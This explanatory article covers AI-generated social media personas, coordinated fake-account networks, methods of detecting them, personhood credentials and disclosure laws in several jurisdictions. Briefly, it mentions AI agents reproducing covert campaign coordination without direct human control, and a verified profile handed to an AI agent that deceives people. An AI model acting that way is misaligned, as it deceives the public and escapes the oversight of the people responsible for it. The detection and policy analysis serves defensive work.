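The alternative is to mark real photographs. A camera can sign each picture when it is taken, using the same C2PA method, and editing programs can add signed records of later changes. Honest photographers have a reason to keep this mark, unlike fraudsters, who want to remove AI labels. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if C2PA metadata supports this, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring such certificates as well as AI labels. A certified photograph would also help a real influencer whose pictures a detector has wrongly flagged, since it is evidence that the detector did not have.

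The signature shows only that a particular camera recorded something. The camera could have photographed a screen showing a generated picture, and a fraudster can hire a real model and take signed pictures of her. Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the signing certificates for its Z6III after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

Most people's phones and cameras still cannot sign pictures, so certification would leave out the pictures they take. It would also leave out older photographs and pictures that lose their signature in editing software or a messaging app. Witnesses to police violence or war crimes may choose not to sign their pictures, because a signature could help someone trace a picture to their device unless the manufacturer has designed the system to prevent this.

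Lacking a certificate matters little while certificates are rare, but it matters more as they spread. Of the same 1,000 pictures, 950 are real photographs and 50 are generated and have no certificate. If 5% of the real photographs have a certificate, about 5% of the uncertified pictures are generated, hardly more than in the whole set. If 90% of the real photographs have one, only 95 remain uncertified, and about a third of the uncertified pictures are generated. Viewers might well treat all the uncertified pictures as fake, although about two-thirds would be photographs of real people.

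## What can an account reveal that a picture cannot?

A certificate or watermark applies to a single file, but an account also has dates, captions, followers and a history, which its operator has to keep consistent. The operators of the 304 pro-Trump TikTok accounts often failed to do this. It is still unclear who ran them, but comparing the accounts showed that many were connected.

The three women who spoke the same line at a racetrack, a stadium and a basketball court also shared a caption, "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", including the missing space. The Star reported that at least 13 accounts had the same ungrammatical bio and emojis. Two characters, a woman in a purple top sitting in a wheelchair and a blonde in braids on a farm, each appeared on several accounts. Clusters of accounts shared profile pictures and sound effects, and several followed one another.

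Other clues appeared only over time. Each clip might pass as real on its own, so a viewer had to see at least two to notice a change. One account's character changed six times in 37 videos. The account began in early February with a brown-eyed brunette in a car, who later had blond hair and blue eyes. The woman whose video Trump reposted changed her accent overnight.

A caption shared by several accounts may only mean that one spammer copied another. A face that appears on several supposedly unrelated accounts is better evidence, because at least some of those accounts must be false, whether the face is generated or stolen. Neither clue identifies who runs the accounts.

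### Linking accounts by what they share

Researchers can make such comparisons automatically. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, studied about 793,000 videos about the US election that 238,000 accounts posted in August and September 2024. For each account, they listed the exact sequences of hashtags it used, the websites it linked to and the five-minute slots in which it posted. They gave rare items more weight:

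weight = number of uses × log(all accounts / accounts that used the item)

With natural logarithms, a hashtag sequence that 68 of the 238,000 accounts used has a weight of about 8.2 per use, compared with about 1.6 for one that 50,000 used. The researchers then compared accounts with the similarity formula that face-matching software uses for templates. Two accounts that each use one rare and one common sequence have a similarity of 0.96 if they share only the rare one and 0.04 if they share only the common one.

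In the August data, this method found 68 accounts with identical hashtag sequences and usernames that all began with the same candidate's name. They posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and more than a third of their videos had synthetic voices.

Posting times can help reveal linked accounts because unrelated accounts rarely post at the same moment. If two unrelated accounts each post five videos a day at random times, about 2.6 of each account's 150 monthly videos will share a five-minute slot with one of the other's. Real people favour the same hours, so the true number would be higher. Luceri's team therefore kept only the most similar 0.5% of pairs. One of the resulting groups sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, which suggests its operators wanted money.

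Some signals did not reveal coordinated accounts. Similar speech and the use of Duets and Stitches, TikTok features for adding to someone else's video, turned up no convincing groups. Shared replies led to a group of committed partisans who showed no sign of working together. Fans, campaign volunteers and people reacting to the same news also behave alike. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) therefore recommends testing detection software against genuine users who post a lot, because comparing bots with random users makes the software look better than it is.

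Investigators often find the first link between accounts by eye. Most of the Moldovan protest accounts had identical or nearly identical profile pictures showing the national coat of arms, according to DFRLab. USC Viterbi's *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) describes how researchers mapped link-sharing in 17.8 million posts on X and then found 15 accounts with the same phrase in their bios. Many of the Twitter accounts with GAN faces that Ricker and colleagues studied were created shortly before the team collected its data, which suggests someone made them in bulk.

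### Scoring an account by its connections

An operator can write any bio but can't make strangers accept a friend request. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe several methods that use this difference. SybilRank, for example, starts with accounts that staff know to be real and gives them "trust". At each step, every account passes its trust to its connections in equal shares:

new trust of an account = sum of (trust of each connection / that connection's number of connections)

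Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are real and all friends with one another. X, Y and Z are fake and also all connected, and Cleo has accepted a request from X. If Ana starts with a trust of 1, the result after three steps is:

| Account | Connections | Trust | Trust per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| X | 3 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
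| Y | 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Z | 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

Only one link leads to the fake accounts, so little trust reaches them. The software has to stop spreading trust early, because after many steps every account would have the same trust per connection.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes a 2012 test of SybilRank on the Spanish social network Tuenti. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts staff inspected after user reports. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later method, SybilEdge, which judges new Facebook accounts by whom they try to befriend and how those people respond. Its AUROC was above 90% even for accounts that had sent only a few friend requests.

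Methods that detect fake accounts by their connections assume that real people mostly reject connection requests from fakes. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a study of the Chinese network Renren in which fake accounts were often embedded in real communities. The assumption is even weaker for persona accounts on Instagram or TikTok, where anyone can follow a public account without its owner's approval. A successful persona has hundreds of thousands of real followers, so her connections may look normal.

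### Which traces last

Most of the clues in the 304 accounts came from carelessness, and better tools will remove them. Clues that come from the operator's purpose or costs should last longer.

| Trace | Who can see it | As operators improve |
|---|---|---|
| Identical captions and bios | Anyone | Disappears, since a language model can word each one differently |
| One character on several accounts | Anyone | Disappears, since a new face costs cents |
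| A face or accent that changes | Anyone who looks back | Fades as identity consistency improves |
| Posts at the same times | Researchers with data | Weakens, though a campaign about one event still has to post around that event |
| The same shop or payment page | Anyone who follows the links | Lasts if the operator sells something, because the money has to arrive somewhere |
| Shared phones and internet addresses | The platform | Lasts unless the operator pays for separate ones |
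| Friends who know the person offline | Those friends | Lasts, because faking them requires real people |

Some operators in the study by Luceri's team were already varying their posts, reordering hashtags and adding unrelated footage beside a copied video. But one group promoted slightly different web addresses that all led to the same page.

Language models also make automated accounts harder for software to detect. Older bot detectors look for repetitive wording and fixed habits, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) notes that newer bots adapt both. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate on accounts run by language models, and adds that software for recognising AI-written text is unreliable on short posts. Coordination may still reveal groups of accounts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*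 (2026) cites research finding that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even without direct human control.

No single piece of evidence is conclusive. Malkamäki and colleagues recommend collecting evidence about the content, the account and its coordination with others, and then asking whether the operator disclosed what they were doing.

### A check before trusting an account

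Someone who only enjoys an account's pictures has little need to investigate it, but it's worth investigating before sending money or intimate pictures, taking health advice or meeting someone. The checks below start with the quickest. Their order is based on the cases so far, not on a trial of the method.

1. Scroll back to the oldest posts and look for sudden changes in the name, face, voice or subject. The Goose promoters' accounts were only weeks old and had a few posts each. An old account is weaker reassurance than it seems, because operators can buy one, as Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out.
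2. Search for the person elsewhere. Put an odd phrase from the bio in quotation marks, run a reverse image search, and look up claimed jobs. Many countries publish registers of doctors and nurses, so a "Dr. Valentine" or a nurse called Emily Hart should be easy to look up. Finding nothing proves little about someone who claims no public role.
3. Look for people who know the person offline, such as a colleague or a mutual friend, and ask them. Friendly comments don't count, since the same operator may have written them.
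4. Watch for requests for money, cryptocurrency or intimate pictures, and for pressure to move to a private chat. Stop there, however well the account did on the first three steps. A real person can also commit fraud.
5. Contact the person through a channel that the account did not supply, such as a phone number you already had, an employer's switchboard or a celebrity's agent. If no such channel exists, treat the person as a stranger.

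The last step is the strongest, but it works mainly against impersonation. Mia Goth's representative could say that the actress had no Instagram account, but nobody can do that for an invented woman. The first four steps therefore matter more with fake personas.

### How much a video call is worth

A video call used to settle most doubts, because a thief with stolen photographs couldn't appear in one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warned in *Personhood credentials* that asking someone to strike a particular pose on camera was becoming less useful, since lifelike avatars could increasingly imitate such movements. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Torpey (2026) recounts the case in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, quoting a post by World, a company that sells protection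 against such calls. Romance fraudsters can also hire a real person to appear on the call.

The remaining value of a call depends on how many fraudsters can pass one. Suppose a match on a dating app is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and 90% of genuine people would agree to a call and pass it:

| Fakes that could pass | Chance that a match who passes is genuine | Chance that a match who refuses or fails is genuine |
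|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. As fakes improve, a successful call quickly becomes weaker evidence that the person is real, but a refusal to call remains a bad sign. Asking about a shared memory helps check someone who claims to be an old friend, but not a stranger. A call alone is not enough evidence to justify sending money.

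### Documents, selfies and paid badges

A platform can also ask the account holder for proof of identity. In a typical document check, the user photographs an identity card and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A liveness test checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. The user may have to turn their head, or the software may change the colours on the screen and check for their reflection on the skin.

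Generators threaten both parts of an identity check, since they can produce a picture of a false document and a video of a moving head. Adler and colleagues want standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks without additional evidence. Reading the chip in a modern passport is a stronger test because the issuing government has digitally signed the data on it, much as OpenAI signs a picture file. But a platform that checks documents learns users' legal names, and a leak of its records could expose everyone who submitted a document.

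Paying for a badge is a much weaker test, and the Goth fan page had one. If a badge costs $10 a month, it adds about a tenth to the cost of running a persona with daily pictures and clips, which is roughly $100. An honest teenager may find the $10 harder to afford than a professional operator does.

Some sites ask for proof only from accounts that look suspicious. Reddit does this with suspected bots, according to Novaknown. This spares most users the trouble, but it depends on the site noticing the right accounts.

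### Proof of personhood

Adler and colleagues proposed a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. An organisation such as a government issues at most one to each applicant, after checking evidence that required them to appear in person at some point. The holder keeps the credential on a phone. The proposal relied on the fact that AI systems at the time could not appear in person or break strong cryptography. The second limit lasts only while the cryptography remains secure.

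When the holder joins a site, the phone sends a **zero-knowledge proof**, a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym for that site. One way to make it is with a hash, the kind of short code that C2PA uses for files:

pseudonym = hash(secret number on the phone, name of the site)

A person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can refuse them a second account or keep them out if it has banned them. The pseudonym depends on the site's name, so the same person gets an unrelated one on another site, and the two sites cannot use the pseudonyms to link the accounts. In a well-designed system, the organisation that issued the credential can't trace its use either.

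Limiting the number of accounts per credential would make networks harder to run. If TikTok allowed three, an operator would need credentials from 102 people to run 304 accounts. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls access, but this would weaken the limit. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials and run 15 accounts, so the operator would need only 21 people.

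Some systems for verifying that users are real people already exist. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes Idena, which requires participants to pass a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. World, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises and confirm that they haven't enrolled before. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 18 million people had enrolled by June 2026, up from 6 million in July 2024. That is about 1% of the number of TikTok users, so the lack of a World ID is not evidence that an account is fake.

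Tinder began showing an optional badge for World ID holders outside Japan in April 2026. Tinder receives proof that a unique human holds the account but no biometric data, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder*. Zoom's business customers have been able to use World ID since October. For Zoom, the software compares the picture taken by the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the call. One check keeps the badge on the account for 24 hours by default, and Torpey reports that employers can extend this to 30 days. A longer period makes the badge weaker evidence of who is on camera now.

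### Objections to proving that you are human

Most objections to World have concerned how it persuades people to enrol. It gave its cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan, and Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that consent obtained this way was not valid and ordered the data deleted. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had already ordered the project to stop, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World says the signed picture stays on the user's phone. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has struggled to win over ordinary users.

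A system can avoid iris scans by relying on government documents, but this would exclude other people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it particularly hard to get one. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from its critics.

A personhood credential should protect anonymity better than a document check, because the site never learns the holder's name. But people may still fear that someone can trace their posts, and so say less. Readers may also dismiss posts by people who refuse a credential. Malkamäki and colleagues point out that a dissident who hides their name under a repressive government is not misleading anyone, unless the anonymous account pretends to belong to somebody else.

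People can also sell or lend their credentials. If credentials can be used without limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, similar to the businesses that already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. A limit raises the price but doesn't stop the trade. If credentials sold for the $100 that Goose's co-founder offered for a secondary Instagram account, 102 of them would cost $10,200, which is a lot for a spammer but little for a government. Regular face checks would make lending harder but also make the system more intrusive.

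### A verified human with an invented face

Even a credential that nobody can forge or rent shows only that a person holds the account. The medical student behind Emily Hart is a real person and could have passed any of these checks. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a verified dating profile to deceive people, or hand it over to an AI agent that does, but they argue that one profile does less damage than many.

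That is true of fake crowds, where the number of accounts creates the effect, but less true of a persona with a million followers, which needs only one account. The creator behind @jessicaa.foster's OnlyFans page, for example, had proved her identity, according to the company. A Tinder user who sees World's badge could also wrongly assume the photographs show the badge's owner.

A platform can narrow the gap by comparing the account holder's face with the pictures on the profile, as Tinder's separate photo verification does with a video selfie. This suits dating apps, where users claim to be the person shown. It would catch an invented face, but not a holder who generates pictures of themselves in a surgeon's scrubs or on a yacht they have never boarded. On Instagram, it would also reject an honest creator such as Luc Thierry, who labelled the profile of the invented Jae Young Joon as AI-generated.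 For such accounts, a platform needs the holder to disclose that the person in the pictures is invented.

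## What must account holders, platforms and AI companies disclose?

On 31 August 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending accounts that present an invented person without disclosing it. The rule covers profiles where AI generated or substantially created the person shown, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*.

The label "AI-generated profile" appears on the profile and beside any of its posts that lack their own AI label. The label beside posts probably matters more, because someone who sees a recommended post may never open the profile. When Instagram finds an unlabelled profile of this kind, it notifies the owner, who can check the Account Status page to see whether the account has been removed from Reels, Explore and other recommendations. Existing followers still see the posts. The owner can get the account recommended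 again by adding the label or by appealing. According to TechRepublic, Instagram admits its detection can be wrong. Instagram promises that adding the label voluntarily will not reduce an account's reach.

The optional "AI creator" label it replaced dated from May 2026. It disclosed only that an account regularly used AI tools, Net Influencer reported, so it could apply equally to Aitana López and to a human photographer who uses synthetic backgrounds. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step* argued that some creators would never identify themselves because they could lose income or their followers' trust. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, was already criticising the company over deepfake disclosure, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*.

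### Enforcement since August

On 2 December Instagram extended the penalty from profiles to single posts and ended the exemption for photorealistic still pictures. A Meta help page had given a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The fake picture of Mia Goth in a T-shirt would therefore need a label today, although leaving it off would only reduce the account's reach, not get the picture removed.

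Cartoons and lightly edited photographs remain exempt (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Instagram can stop recommending an entire profile if it repeatedly posts unlabelled material. It has also started to warn people before they publish a file with signs of AI use, which should help people who forgot to add a label. On Facebook, the equivalent profile label now reads "AI-generated Page".

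There is little public evidence of how well these measures work. Meta told the technology site CNET that it would start detecting unlabelled profiles in the weeks after the August announcement. The López profile had the new label by October, but her agency had already disclosed that she was artificial. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives totals for posts with the "AI info" label, counting only those whose label somebody saw or clicked. These totals can rise because more people disclose or post synthetic pictures, and they omit posts that should have been labelled but weren't.

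Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because the company has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that more real pictures will also be mislabelled as synthetic.

Outsiders could check part of this by revisiting the accounts that Indicator and WIRED named and looking for labels. They could not see which accounts Instagram has stopped recommending, because only the owner can see Account Status. Researchers would need their own test accounts to see whether Instagram still recommends the unlabelled ones.

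### Rules on the other platforms

Most platforms regulate posts and have no special rule for accounts built around an invented person. The table gives Instagram's rules as of December 2026 and the other platforms' rules as of early 2026, so some details may have changed.

| Platform | What the account holder must disclose | Penalty for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic pictures, realistic video and sound, and an AI-generated person as the face of a profile | No recommendations |
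| TikTok | Realistic AI-made pictures, video and sound | TikTok can label, restrict or remove the post |
| YouTube | Realistic scenes that never happened, and AI changes to real people or events | YouTube can add a label, and repeat offenders risk their videos and advertising income |
| LinkedIn | Fake or altered media showing a person doing something they did not do | Removal of the post or limits on the account |
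| X | AI videos of armed conflict, for creators who earn a share of advertising income | 90 days without that income, then permanent exclusion |

LinkedIn is the strictest towards personas. Its terms require each profile to belong to a real person, so an invented recruiter would break them even if honestly labelled. X is the most permissive. It bans deceptive media likely to cause serious harm, but it does not generally require account holders to label an invented face. The accounts on X that promoted the $ORAMAMA token posted war stories, so the conflict rule might have applied to some of their videos. It would hardly have deterred them, since they made their money from the token.

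### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, distinguishes between the provider, the company that supplies a generator, and the deployer, the person who publishes what the generator makes. If an advertising studio in Madrid uses Gemini Omni to make a clip of an invented woman, Google is the provider and the studio is the deployer.

Google has to ensure that the file contains a machine-readable mark and that software can detect the file as AI-made. Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The studio has to tell viewers that the picture is AI-made, and it can't rely on Google's invisible watermark to do so. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that viewers must be able to notice a disclosure without special tools,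 at the latest when they first encounter the picture. A notice that is easy to miss, such as one under layers of menus, does not count.

A line in the profile's bio is therefore not enough for pictures that reach people through recommendations. An operator may use a platform's labelling tool if the resulting label is clear. Instagram's labels may not always meet that condition, since viewers had to open the description to find four in ten of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked.

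The deployer's duty applies only to professional use. The Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so someone who earns TikTok payouts from generated protest videos has to label them, while someone who posts deepfakes for fun does not. The duty also does not cover pictures generated before August.

The marking duty only partly covers open-weight models. It applies to complete image generators, even those released under a free licence. The Commission exempts components such as models that are not AI systems in themselves, but encourages their developers to build in marks. A developer that publishes only a model's weights may therefore have no marking duty, while a company that builds an app on those weights does.

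Platforms have few duties under the Act when they only host other people's posts. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels but cannot fine platforms that remove them under Article 50. A platform becomes a provider if it offers its own generator, as Meta does. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible way to do so.

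Article 50 also requires suppliers of chatbots to design them so that people learn they are talking to a machine. The Commission's examples of such chatbots include AI companions and bots on social media. The duty does not apply if a human properly reviews and sends the answers.

### Is an invented person a deepfake?

Under the Act, content is a deepfake only if it resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. On a literal reading, a portrait of a woman who has never existed resembles no existing person, so the persona's operator could argue that there is nothing to disclose.

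The Commission rejects that reading. Under its guidelines, resembling someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed" is enough, and realistic AI-generated personas count as "persons" in the definition. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* lists plausibly existing subjects among the final text's additions to the May 2026 draft. Krogstad's dancing rabbit would still fall outside the definition, because the Commission excludes scenes that defy biology and have no potential to mislead, such as an elephant driving a car.

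One reasonable objection to this interpretation is that if "existing" includes everything that could exist, the word excludes only impossible things, such as dragons and flying people. Lawmakers could have written "realistic" if that was what they meant. The Commission answers that the rule is meant to prevent deception and fraud, and a fraudster can use an invented face as well as a copied one. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the law means. Following the guidelines is still safer for operators, particularly since many persona pictures include a real place or product that brings them under the definition anyway.

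The other half of the definition, the false appearance of authenticity, depends on the audience. The operator's intentions are irrelevant, which the law firm Reed Smith expects to surprise many businesses. The Commission tells deployers to consider everyone they can expect to see the picture, including children and people with little experience of AI. López's regular followers know that she is artificial, but her audience also includes strangers to whom Instagram recommends her posts.

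### Fines and the code of practice

A provider or deployer who breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. If an agency's only income were the €10,000 a month that the press has reported for Aitana López, its turnover would be €120,000 a year and its maximum fine would be €3,600. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them.

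PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission has also backed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which independent experts drew up. Regulators will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. The code is useful to a company that makes AI generators and has a legal department, but a student running one persona is unlikely to sign it.

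### Laws outside the EU

New York has the law that fits advertising personas most closely. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement there must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. A synthetic performer is an AI-made human performer whom viewers would not recognise as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Film and game advertisements are exempt if the character appears in the same way in the work itself. Media that carry an advertisement are not liable.

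Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission has banned businesses from creating or buying testimonials by people who do not exist. Businesses that do so knowingly face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule does not mention labels, and it applies whether the face is AI-generated or from a photo library.

Since August 2026, California has required companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in pictures, video and sound, give users the option of a visible mark, and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users the origin data they find in a file, and sites that offer models for download may not knowingly host generators that leave out the required marks. The rule for download sites covers some of the open-weight models that the EU's rules may miss.

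China places duties on account holders, platforms and AI companies. Since September 2025, companies that run AI generators have had to add visible labels and metadata marks to the files they produce, and users have had to declare synthetic content when they post it. Platforms check the metadata and sort posts into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. Labeling a post as suspected is more honest than giving a plain yes or no, because viewers can see that the platform is guessing. A user can ask the generator company for a file without a visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

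India's rules, in force since February 2026, require large platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic posts. A platform that knowingly ignores violations can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The definition of synthetic content covers material that people would probably take for a natural person, which seems to include invented people.

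South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to label lifelike output clearly. Violations carry fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. People who only use such a service to make a persona have no duty under the act. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to require labels on AI-made advertisements, after a wave of fake experts selling food and medicines.

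### Three accounts under these rules

**A disclosed virtual model.** Aitana López's agency has few difficulties. Her profile label satisfies Instagram, and under EU rules the agency, not each designer, must ensure that viewers of new pictures can see a disclosure. The agency could try to use the EU's lighter rules for deepfakes in evidently fictional works, which require only a discreet notice that does not spoil the work. It would probably fail, because López's pictures look like any other influencer's. The Commission also lists a synthetic influencer demonstrating a sponsored product as an example that does not qualify. If a brand showed her in an advertisement in New York, the advertisement would need its own disclosure.

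Staff write López's paid chats, so the chatbot duty does not apply. A fan will learn that her face is synthetic, but none of these AI rules requires the agency to disclose that several employees may be taking turns answering.

Instagram's rule seems to address undisclosed advertising personas like the young men who promoted the dating app Goose. *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people* (Lacsina, 2026) describes them as part of the rule's background. Yet the penalty, a loss of recommendations, would barely have affected them, because their operators recruited users through direct messages and Close Friends lists. Removing the accounts or limiting their messages would have affected them more.

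The law is more useful here because regulators can find an app's owner. In the EU, responsibility would depend on who decided to use AI. A company is still the deployer when contractors work under its control, but not when it only commissions advertising and leaves the methods to an agency. It is unknown whether Goose told its helpers to generate the men. In New York, penalties for two dozen accounts would total $116,000 if each counted as a separate violation ($1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 23), but a court would first have to accept that a flirtatious message with a sign-up code is an advertisement. The federal ban on invented testimonials might also apply if any of the men claimed to use the app.

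**An anonymous operator abroad.** The student behind Emily Hart earned money from the account, so the EU would treat the work as professional. Living in India would not exempt the student, because the Commission applies the labelling duty to deployers outside the EU who can foresee an audience in the EU. It gives posting deepfakes on the open internet as an example. The law firm Bird & Bird reads this as broad territorial reach. In practice, enforcement seems very unlikely, because a European authority would have to get the student's name from Meta and then collect a fine in India, over an account aimed at Americans.

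Instagram can stop recommending the account as soon as it recognises the invented face, without knowing the operator's name and wherever the operator lives. The operator can then start again with a new account and a new face, but loses the existing followers. Someone who posted the same pictures unpaid, out of conviction, would probably be exempt from the EU's labelling duty, but not from Instagram's rule. A government's paid propagandist would not be exempt from the EU duty, but is even less likely than the student to pay a fine.

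### Is disclosure enough?

People who defend disclosure as the main remedy argue that viewers should be free to choose. Someone who knows that López is artificial and follows her anyway has not been deceived. A ban would take that choice away and also restrict film-makers, artists and people who use an avatar because they dislike being on camera.

Viewers can learn from a label how a picture was made, but not whether its message is true. Even with a label, the Amish woman on Melanskia's account would still be recommending a supplement that nobody has tested in a clinical study. Labels also don't help people whose faces or videos an operator has copied, and the Commission stresses that a disclosed deepfake can still be illegal. Clark and Lewandowsky found that some viewers still rely on a video after accepting that it is fake. For health claims and fraud, the existing bans on false advertising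 matter more than labels.

Whether disclosure rules burden only the honest depends partly on how often platforms detect unlabelled personas and how heavily they penalize them. Suppose that a persona earns $1,000 a month, that a label would cut this by 20%, and that Instagram has a 10% chance of detecting an unlabelled persona each month. An operator who omits the label will go undetected for ten months on average, earning $2,000 more than an honest competitor, and can then recover any lost reach by adding the label. To make hiding unprofitable, detection would have to cost the account more than $2,000, or two and a half months of a labelled account's income. If Instagram caught half of the hidden personas each month, a penalty of $400 would be enough.

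The figures are invented, but they show what the rule depends on. Instagram could improve detection, or it could make accounts that hid the truth wait before they return to recommendations. The August rule does not seem to require such a wait. This option is easier than improving detection, but it would also punish real people who fail to win an appeal.

The objection is weaker for businesses. A supplement brand, an advertising agency or an AI generator company is identifiable and has something to lose, so it has a reason to comply even if detection is poor. Disclosure laws also give a brand grounds to insist on labels in its contracts. Fraudsters and covert campaigners still won't label anything. At most, a disclosure rule gives the platform a simple reason to act against them without first proving fraud or finding out who is behind the account.

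Satire is harder to fit into disclosure rules because a label may spoil the joke. The EU's lighter rules let satirists disclose in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work, but only if viewers can easily tell that it is satire. A parody that fools people for the first ten seconds may not qualify. A 2024 California election law allowed AI parodies of candidates only with a disclaimer as large as the biggest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign ad using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The judge observed that the required text would have filled the whole screen, blocked most of the law within weeks, and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech.

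Anonymous speakers also have some legal protection. In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An AI label takes away much less anonymity than Ohio did, because it reveals that a face is synthetic, not who runs the account. A dissident who uses a generated face could accept the label and stay anonymous, though readers might find the account less credible.

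Wrong labels are the greater risk to anonymity. If Instagram mistakes a pseudonymous user for an AI-generated persona, that person must either accept the label or convince a reviewer that they are real. The obvious evidence is an identity document or a live video, which some pseudonymous users are trying to avoid giving.
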